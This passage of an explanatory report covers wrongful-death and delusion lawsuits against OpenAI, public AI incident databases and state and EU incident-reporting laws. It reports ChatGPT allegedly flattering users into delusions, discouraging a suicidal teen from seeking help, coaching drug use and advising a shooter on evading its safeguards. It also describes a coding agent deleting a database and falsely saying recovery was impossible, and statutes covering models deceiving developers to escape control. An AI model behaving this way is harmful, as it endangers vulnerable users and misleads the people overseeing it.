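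Some people who allege that ChatGPT made them delusional are suing for themselves. In November 2025 two law firms filed seven suits against OpenAI, four of them over people who had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). Allan Brooks, a Canadian, brought one of the other three. In 2025 he became convinced over about three weeks that he and ChatGPT had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. He gave the whole transcript to The New York Times, which reported that he had repeatedly asked the chatbot whether the discovery was real and that it had assured him it was. He stopped believing this after he described the discovery to a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, which answered that it was very unlikely to be true.

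Brooks's case is better evidence than most about how a delusion can grow in conversation with a chatbot, because journalists could read the whole exchange and he can answer questions about what he believed and when.

### Joshua Enneking, Austin Gordon and Samuel Nelson

Karen Enneking filed another of the seven November suits, over the death of her 26-year-old son, Joshua. She alleges that he asked ChatGPT what would lead OpenAI to alert the authorities, then described his plans in detail on the day he died, but nobody intervened. At the time, OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police. All seven plaintiffs claim that the company released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and dangerously sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

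Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man from Colorado, died in autumn 2025. His mother, Stephanie Gray, alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death to him and turned a children's book he loved into a lullaby about dying.

Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an accidental drug overdose. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that GPT-4o acted as a "drug coach" that encouraged dangerous use and failed to warn him about lethal combinations, according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). A safeguard that looks for signs of despair could miss a user like this, who wants to enjoy himself and trusts the chatbot's advice on how to take drugs safely.

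### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother, her younger brother, five students and an educational assistant. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened a second one and kept using ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The company did not tell the police about the banned account, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" for this.

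Families filed the first seven suits in April. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the account had already been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", and the plaintiffs' lawyers say that OpenAI's own safety team had identified the shooter. Another 30 plaintiffs later brought the number of claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, and the government of British Columbia is also suing.

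The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew enough to warn the police and didn't, and that ChatGPT itself was defective and made the attack more likely. Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, has reported that the chatbot praised a weapon accessory the attacker had made. According to CP24, the magazine also described ChatGPT advising her on how to get around its own safeguards.

OpenAI first argued, in September, that the suits belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). On 7 December it asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. California has required therapists to act on certain threats by their patients since the 1970s, but OpenAI says no such duty applies to it. It also accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, saying that ChatGPT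 had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026).

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs secret and ordered their release on 8 December. She held back the conversations about weapons and explosives until the parties agree on how to handle them.

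### Where the lawsuits stand

In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) ordered that 12 similar lawsuits against OpenAI from different California counties be heard by one judge. They include the suits over Raine, Adams, Enneking and Gordon. OpenAI supported the move, while Raine's parents opposed it. The order paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. Judge Ethan Schulman now handles them, and the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

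| Case | Deaths | Court | Latest main step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Sewell Setzer, 14 | Federal, Florida | Settlement in principle, January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Adam Raine, 16 | State, California | Joined the coordinated group, February 2026 |
| First County Bank v. OpenAI | Suzanne Adams, 83 | State, California | Joined the coordinated group, February 2026 |
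| Lyons v. OpenAI | Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56 | Federal, California | Judge refused to dismiss or pause the case, April 2026 |
| Enneking v. OpenAI | Joshua Enneking, 26 | State, California | Joined the coordinated group, February 2026 |
| Gray v. OpenAI | Austin Gordon, 40 | State, California | Joined the coordinated group, February 2026 |
| Suit by Samuel Nelson's parents | Samuel Nelson, 19 | State, California | Filed May 2026 |
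| Tumbler Ridge suits | Eight victims and the shooter | Federal, California | Order to release chat logs and motion to dismiss, December 2026 |

None of these steps settles whether a chatbot caused a death. Much of the argument so far is about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas someone harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence. Some would call the rules for products "highly punitive", according to slides from George Mason University (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Raine's parents argue that it is a product that was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

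The answer will affect how much the families have to prove about OpenAI's conduct, but under either set of rules they have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the harm.

### How a conversation could do harm

The lawyers who asked for the coordinated proceeding describe a similar process in all their cases. They blame ChatGPT's tendency to agree, its memory for personal details, its human-like empathy and its prompts to continue the conversation. They also say it can take the place of other people because it is available at any hour.

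Chatbots tend to agree with users at least partly because of how they are trained. Companies train them on people's judgements of which replies are better, and people often prefer replies that agree with them, so the training makes agreement more likely, even when the user is wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up ratings, and that its checks before release had not stopped the update.

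This episode shows that ordinary training can accidentally make a chatbot more sycophantic. It does not explain Adam Raine's death, because he died two weeks before the update came out. His parents claim that GPT-4o had been too agreeable since its launch in May 2024, and the withdrawal of one later update does not settle whether they are right.

Agreement is harmless in most conversations, but it becomes dangerous when a false belief grows over many messages. Suppose a user writes that a neighbour is spying on him. A sycophantic chatbot treats the fear as fact and suggests a reason for it, perhaps that the neighbour's new camera faces his window. The user then cites the camera as proof in his next message. The model's input now contains the belief and apparent evidence for it, some of which the model supplied, and later replies build on that. If the chatbot's memory feature has stored the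 belief, it can also reappear in a new chat.

Soelberg's estate alleges that sycophancy and stored details of earlier conversations deepened his psychosis in this way. Emotional mirroring could deepen despair in the same way. A chatbot that matches the tone of a hopeless message may comfort the user, but it also gives him another hopeless message to respond to. Friends can do this too, but few are available for four hours a day, and most would eventually get frightened and call for help.

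OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that long conversations also weaken the safeguards that should interrupt this process. One likely reason is that a model tends to continue in the style of the text it receives. After weeks of intimate conversation, that text contains many examples of the chatbot acting as a confidant and few of it insisting that the user seek outside help. The heaviest users would then get the least protection. Edelson PC alleges that Raine was having more than 300 chats a day by April.

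The evidence that these mechanisms exist is stronger than the evidence that they changed what a particular person did. OpenAI has admitted to the flattering update and to the weakening of safeguards, and it had no reason to invent either. Researchers can also test for both by having simulated users talk to chatbots. The effect on a particular person is much harder to test, and the public evidence for it is mostly allegations. In their petition, the lawyers wrote that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". Brooks's transcript is consistent with that, but one man's experience is not enough to tell how many people are susceptible.

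### What the companies changed

Character.AI made the most drastic change. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

OpenAI published its account of ChatGPT's safeguards, including their weakness in long conversations, on the day Raine's parents sued. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours of use and get a notification if the system detects signs of acute distress. The safety summaries and the Trusted Contact feature came later. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many of the lawsuits, from ChatGPT.

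These changes show that more protection was technically possible, but they are not admissions of fault. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove that the earlier version was negligent, because allowing this would discourage companies from fixing their products.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father sued OpenAI in October, in one of three suits announced together by Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs against technology companies. He alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and presented death as noble. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, he said that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. He also alleges that when Mathias wrote about suicide, the chatbot did not end the conversation or alert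 emergency services.

If this is accurate, ChatGPT's safeguards could still fail badly about eight months after OpenAI described the problem. However, the changes may have made such failures much rarer, and a lawsuit about one failure cannot establish whether they did.

### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

A chatbot caused a death, in the ordinary sense, if the person would not have died without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and "without it" could mean without any chatbot or with a better-designed one. Without ChatGPT, Adam Raine might have confided in a person, in another chatbot or in nobody. A safer ChatGPT might have firmly refused his requests, and his parents might have received a warning. The lawsuits mostly concern the comparison with a better-designed chatbot, since their central claim is that the design was defective.

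California juries usually have to decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct need not be the only cause, or even the main one, so Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts do not by themselves defeat his parents' case. But conduct generally doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. The jury has to find it more likely than not that the conduct was a substantial factor, a much lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial.

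A complete transcript can help answer that question by showing whether a false belief first appeared in the user's messages or the chatbot's, and whether the user was about to do something protective but changed his mind after a reply. The closest example in the complaint by Raine's parents is his message about wanting someone to stop him. He wrote it on 27 March, the chatbot discouraged him from acting on that wish, and he died 15 days later. This is stronger evidence than even many sympathetic replies to sad messages, because it identifies a particular chance of rescue that the chatbot may have prevented. Even so, nobody knows whether he would have acted on the wish, or what would have happened if he had.

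Changes over time are weaker evidence. Edelson PC alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of content that ChatGPT must refuse, and that Raine's messages containing self-harm language then increased tenfold. The rule change may have caused the increase, but a worsening illness could have produced the same increase under the old rules. Comparing similar users before and after the change would help separate these explanations, but only OpenAI has the data.

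Raine had thousands of chats with ChatGPT, and his parents' lawyers naturally quoted the worst of them in the complaint. If the quotations are accurate, they are enough to establish that ChatGPT failed, but they cannot show what the rest of the conversations were like or what else was happening in his life.

OpenAI's figures are selective too. In the Tumbler Ridge case, it reported 1,800 refusals but not the total number of prompts the shooter sent. The count also doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote when it did answer. OpenAI has asked the public to trust a full reading of Raine's chats, but it fought to keep Van Rootselaar's sealed. It cited privacy law and the police investigation, though Judge Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy.

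Even a complete log would contain only the conversation. Suicide researchers try to fill such gaps with a psychological autopsy, in which they interview relatives and friends and review medical and other records. Lawyers in these cases can gather much of the same material before trial, but a settlement like the one in the Setzer case usually keeps it private.

The plaintiffs have more to prove for the claim that OpenAI should have warned the police. They have to show that the police would have taken a report seriously, would have had the power to act on it, and would have prevented the shooting, which came more than seven months after OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account. The content of the chats matters less for this claim than what the police already knew about her and what they usually do with such reports.

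Statistics can only partly establish whether a chatbot caused a suicide. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, by OpenAI's count, so some users would have died by suicide that year whatever it wrote to them. If a certain kind of heavy use doubled the risk, about half of the suicides among those users would be due to the chatbot, but it might be impossible to tell which half from the transcripts. If it raised the risk by 20%, the share would be about one in six. A family could not use that figure alone to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused a particular death, although a 20% increase across millions of users would mean many additional deaths.

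## How public databases collect and classify incidents

Several organisations collect cases like those of PocketOS and Adam Raine, and people often cite the totals as evidence of how fast harm from AI is growing. The three main public collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. All three rely mostly on news reports, but they differ in who or what reads the reports and what must have happened for a case to count.

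### The AI Incident Database

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database (AIID) a news article, court filing or social media post about something that went wrong, and a human editor decides whether to include it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a report as one source document and an incident as the event it describes, so twenty articles and a later lawsuit about the same event should count as one incident.

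The editor checks that a specific event occurred, that it involved an identifiable AI system, that the system helped cause harm or near harm, and that the evidence is adequate. The test for causation is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The editor doesn't decide who is right, so the sources only have to allege that the AI contributed, and a lawsuit over a suicide can qualify before there is a verdict.

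Unlike the OECD, the AIID counts near harm as an incident, but only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously qualifies if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if it detects the fault and shuts itself down. The three actions that Anthropic's auto mode blocked probably wouldn't qualify, because the classifier that stopped them is part of the product. Editors also normally exclude false chatbot answers that nobody relied on and service outages with no serious consequences.

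### The OECD monitor

The OECD relies mostly on language models to select and classify incidents. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that starts with Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups concern AI. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label among its articles.

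Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary from three of the articles and fills in fields such as the type of harm. It also compares each new event with similar earlier ones to avoid duplicates. But the system collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries. A single death could therefore be listed several times, because it can make the news again when the family sues, when the company responds and when a judge rules. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles report.

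### AIAAIC and the totals

AIAAIC works more like the AIID. Anyone can submit a case, people review it, and the public can read the results in a spreadsheet. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the two databases and found only six fields in common, including the date, developer and deployer (the person or organisation that put the system to use).

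| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| How cases arrive | Public submissions | Automated news feed | Public submissions |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | Human reviewers |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm (incident) or plausible harm (hazard) | A public disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, as well as controversies |
| Some of the fields | Developer, deployer, harmed parties, systems involved | Harm type, severity, industry, affected groups, AI task | Country, sector, technology, purpose, transparency |
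| Size | 1,460 incidents, mid-2026 | About 19,660 incidents and hazards, early December 2026 | 905 cases, May 2024 |

The mid-2026 count comes from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which also found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* at that time. That total of 14,530 has since grown by about a third, according to the monitor's live list. The list grew by roughly 28 entries a day between about 10 November and 6 December.

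The only more recent figure for AIAAIC combines it with the AIID. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three collections in September 2026, removed duplicates and events without harm, and kept 9,001 incidents since 2016. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of them. Since the AIID held about 1,460 incidents a few months earlier, AIAAIC probably contributed well over a thousand that the AIID lacked. The OECD monitor supplied the other 6,129, a third fewer than it had listed as incidents in mid-2026.

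The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, publishes yearly totals for the AIID. It lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to the security company RockCyber. The 2024 total was 56.4% higher than the 2023 total, which implies about 149 incidents in 2023. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the totals change because editors continue to add incidents to past years.

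ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 300 million to about 850 million in 2025, by the figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected, so the 55% rise in incidents that year does not show that AI became more dangerous to use. Most of the incidents also have little to do with failures of coding agents or chatbots. In the merged collection, 43% concern malicious use, such as scams and deepfakes, and only 13% fall under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The OECD notes on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, though they seem to get more attention.

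### The Replit deletion in two databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD monitor both include the Replit deletion, but their entries differ on what happened to the data. The AIID entry, *Incident 1152*, links to five news reports and names the editor responsible. Its short description uses "reportedly" three times. It also notes that the agent wrongly claimed a rollback was impossible, "delaying recovery", which implies that Lemkin got data back, but the next sentence still refers to "significant data loss".

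The OECD's AI-generated explanation wrongly refers to "permanent data loss". The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), one of the five reports in the AIID, quotes Lemkin's post that the rollback had worked. He posted this on 19 July, the day after the AIID's date for the deletion. Because the OECD's software generates the text when it adds an entry, an early error can remain after the facts are known.

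The labels that researchers use to search for and count cases can also be inconsistent or wrong. In the OECD monitor, the Replit deletion has the task labels "content generation" and "interaction support/chatbots", while the very similar PocketOS deletion has "content generation" and "goal-driven organisation". A search for chatbot incidents would therefore find one coding agent and miss the other. PocketOS's customers rent out cars, but the OECD entry lists real estate among the industries, presumably because its summary calls the company's product a "rental management platform".

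The AIID labels incidents using a scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which divides AI risks into seven domains and 24 narrower types. Software put the Replit case under type 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", and recorded the cause as an AI, the timing as after deployment and the outcome as unintentional. None of these labels separates an overeager action from an honest mistake, so they can't show which is more common.

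Human editors seem better than automatic text comparison at spotting related incidents. An editor linked the Replit entry to one about Google's Gemini coding tool, which reportedly deleted a user's files the same month. The site's text comparison suggested an incident in which a security robot fell into a fountain.

### Hazards and duplicates

In March 2026 Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code, partly to stop the agent from deleting files by mistake. Nobody reported any harm, but the OECD monitor listed the launch as a hazard, under the title *Anthropic Introduces Claude Code 'Auto Mode' with Safety Guardrails*. The monitor's models labelled five of the ten attached articles as hazards and the other five as "complementary information", or background news. Three of the five articles labelled as hazards came from a single website.

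Almost any capable product could plausibly do damage, including an agent that acts without asking. The OECD's monitor even recorded a hazard when a small plane landed itself safely after an emergency (*First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency*, 2025). Entries from early December 2026 include a speech by the head of MI6 about the dangers of AI and a $10 million fund to protect cryptocurrencies from it. Hazards made up more than a third of the monitor's entries in mid-2026, so quoting the full total as a number of incidents overstates the harm considerably.

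The models also classify some events as incidents when no harm occurred. In one December entry, bank staff in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a scammer who had used AI-generated photos. The model classified this as an incident, although the explanation describes the harm as "narrowly averted" and the OECD's definition requires harm to have occurred.

Duplicates may distort the count even more. On 4 December the monitor listed the same fall in the price of Bitcoin twice, under different headlines. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles about the problem, they had one individual case left for 2024 and three for 2025. An increase of two cases is too small to establish a trend. The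 three cases are probably an undercount, since the lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 alone concerned four people who had died by suicide.

### Six filters between an event and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case has to pass before it appears in a public database. The table applies them to PocketOS and to Adam Raine's death.

| Filter | PocketOS deletion | Adam Raine's death |
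|---|---|---|
| Detection: the harm is noticeable | Customers arrived to collect cars and found no booking | A death does not go unnoticed |
| Attribution: someone sees that AI played a part | The founder could see the agent's command | Someone had to read his conversations with ChatGPT |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | The founder kept the command and the agent's replies | The conversations survived |
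| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | The founder published it the next day | His parents sued about four months later |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | The post spread widely and the press covered it | The press covered the lawsuit |
| Scope: the case fits the definition | Harm to property qualifies | An allegation is enough for the AIID, but under the OECD's definition ChatGPT must have contributed to the death |

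Similar cases can easily fail at one of these points. A company that restores its data from a backup within the hour has little reason to tell its customers that an agent deleted it, so the case fails at disclosure. A family that never opens the chat history will not connect a suicide with a chatbot, so the case fails at attribution. Other families may see the connection but prefer to grieve in private.

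Losses compound across the six filters. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, one in 64 would end up in the database, and if each let through 90%, about half would. Nobody has measured what share each filter lets through, and the shares surely differ between kinds of harm.

Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to be best at capturing sudden, dramatic harm to an individual English speaker with the means to be heard, especially when AI is obviously involved, and worst at capturing slow or diffuse harm that is hard to trace to AI. A teenager's death that leads to an American lawsuit therefore has a good chance of being included. There is almost no chance of including the case of someone who grows more isolated and deluded over a year of conversation with a chatbot but never sues or talks to a journalist. Among coding failures, a wiped production database is much more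 likely to appear than a subtle error that corrupts a few records a week.

### Who reports, and from where

The evidence of bias is strongest for the AIID, which records who submitted each case. Agarwal and Nene found that, as of May 2024, the top seven submitters, counting all anonymous submissions as one, accounted for more than 70% of its 657 incidents. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents, and one of them, Daniel Atherton, had submitted 23% of the total. Atherton also co-wrote the editorial guide and edited the Replit entry. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found a similar pattern among the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, most had submitted one, and the top submitters were current or former editors.

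By mid-2026 the AIID had received 4,932 submissions from 123 named contributors and 934 from anonymous ones. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, according to the database's correspondence with Mengesha and colleagues. A yearly total may therefore rise because one volunteer had more free time.

The sources are mostly in English. In Agarwal and Nene's data, The Guardian supplied the most reports, followed by The Verge, The New York Times and The Washington Post. In AIAAIC, 46.9% of cases were in the United States and 2.3% in India. Even if Americans use more AI products, that alone is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference with a country of over a billion people. The OECD's news feed covers more languages and has recent entries from Hungary, Vietnam and South Korea, but it includes only incidents the press has covered.

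The definitions of an incident are also inconsistent. Agarwal and Nene found AIAAIC entries about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-generated introductions, and about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures. They argue that the first does not meet the OECD's definition of an incident, and that whether the second counts as an incident depends on the definition used. Another entry covers a period when ChatGPT produced gibberish. AIID editors would probably leave it out unless someone was harmed.

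### Classifying trends instead of events

The MIT scheme and the OECD's labels classify single events. Mengesha and colleagues propose classifying trends, because a raw count depends on how readily people report harm and how much they use AI, as well as how often that use does harm. An analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the total harm, *H*, and the exposure, *E*, in two periods and compares the ratio *H/E* between them.

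The trend is "escalating" if exposure and the ratio both rise, and "mitigating" if exposure rises but the ratio falls, although the total harm may still grow. It is "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but the ratio rises, and "receding" if both fall. When the evidence is too weak, the analyst should call the trend "unclassifiable". The preferred evidence is a direct measurement, then a combination of partial sources, then expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate.

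Mengesha and colleagues applied this method to conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The estimated share with such responses fell from 60% to about 33%, so the trend counts as "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, they gave that label a weight of 58.6%, against 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

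These millions are poor responses, which count as failures here, and only a few of them may have led to harm. The result also depends heavily on OpenAI's figures for how often its models responded badly, which the researchers multiplied by the number of conversations to estimate *H*. Dividing *H* by *E* therefore just gives those figures back, averaged over the year. OpenAI obtained them from especially challenging conversations, so the failure rates are probably too high for ordinary ones. The researchers also had to assume that other companies' chatbots performed as well as OpenAI's. The scheme is a sensible way to organise evidence, but the downward trend here comes from OpenAI's assessment of its own models.

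### What companies told investors

Companies often know about failures that journalists never hear of. Allmendinger and colleagues looked for signs of such failures in the reports that US-listed companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The reports must describe "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can be liable for misleading statements in them.

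The researchers found 1,901 incidents, out of the 9,001 merged, for which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. An LLM judge, a language model that labels records in place of a human, assigned each incident and each relevant passage in the filings to one of MIT's 24 risk types. Its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

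In half of the cases (950), the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 845 it mentioned the risk both before and after, in 99 only afterwards and in seven only before. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases (1.7%). They disclosed the type of risk in 67% of cases involving technical failures, but in only 2% of those involving harm to society, such as disinformation. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in only 8 of its 150 incidents.

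Disclosure has improved, with the share of incidents involving a risk not mentioned in the company's filings falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the test was lenient, since a general sentence about the risks of the company's AI could count as a match. Alphabet, for example, passed for an incident in which its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, because its filings had warned of that type of risk.

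The low 1.7% figure does not prove that companies broke the law or hid anything. An incident can seriously harm one user without affecting the value of a company as large as Alphabet, and a company may report it outside its SEC filings. The study also leaves out companies that did not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. SEC filings therefore offer little help with the cases in the previous two sections, and the public depends on victims, lawyers and reporters for information about them.

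### Learning from cases

The AIID's founders modelled it on aviation, where investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents so that other airlines and manufacturers can avoid the same mistakes. A collection can serve that purpose without being complete or representative, and the founders did not design the AIID to measure rates. Atherton and McGregor themselves warn researchers not to present counts as "comparative safety rates" without a defensible measure of exposure.

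This defence is weaker for the OECD monitor, because the OECD promotes it as a way to "show risk patterns" for policymakers. Those patterns may reflect news coverage rather than actual risk, and the website does describe the tool as an "automated media discourse monitor".

Richards and colleagues doubt that the AIID achieves even its original aim, because news articles rarely include enough technical detail for an engineer to learn from. The database began recording companies' official responses in 2023, partly to fill that gap, but only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one. Richards and colleagues see more value in the collection as a record of who does and doesn't accept responsibility after a failure.

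They also cite a case in which people did learn from an incident. In a 2022 study of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, the researcher Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the company's culture. Macrae could do this because public authorities had investigated the crash and published their findings, which has not happened for most incidents in the database.

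## What the law requires companies to report

Public databases depend on journalists, victims and lawyers to make cases public. AI companies have much better records of what their systems do, and several new laws require them to report some incidents to the authorities. But most of these laws are meant for catastrophes, so they cover very little of the harm described so far.

### California, New York and Illinois

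The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk
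- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or unauthorised access to them, if this leads to death or injury
- deception by a model against its own developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke it

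A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

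The bill's history helps explain why the threshold is so high. It followed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic harm from the most powerful models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a working group to find another approach.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition almost word for word but give companies less time. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

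| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
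| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| First annual summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

In all three states, a developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A user who appears to be planning a shooting does not count as a critical safety incident, so the rule does not cover cases like Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI banned the attacker's account but did not tell the police.

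A developer has to give the date of the incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and the reasons it qualifies for reporting. The developer doesn't have to say how many people were using the model or how often similar incidents had happened before. Members of the public can submit reports too, but the authorities don't have to review them.

California and New York can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million for failing to report, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty. A state can also sue over an incident itself. According to the Los Angeles Times, California did so in November 2026, alleging that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the company's inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

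### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads" to a single death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

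The Act contains two separate duties to report such incidents. Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness, or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Providers must report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. *Article 73*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, gives them up to 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if critical infrastructure was disrupted.

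After the first report, Article 73 also requires more than the American laws do. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes before it has told the authorities. If providers and regulators publish what they learn, their findings could provide some of the technical detail that news reports lack.

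These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national arrangements were running late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

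The Act's amended *Article 113* postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but apparently not Article 73, which requires incident reports. The duty to report has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but it seems to bind nobody until December 2027, because no system legally counts as high-risk before then. Even after that date, Orrick notes, a system already on the market will generally be exempt unless its provider substantially modifies it.

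The second duty, in Article 55, matters more for chatbots and coding agents. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those that pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

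### What SB 243 will count

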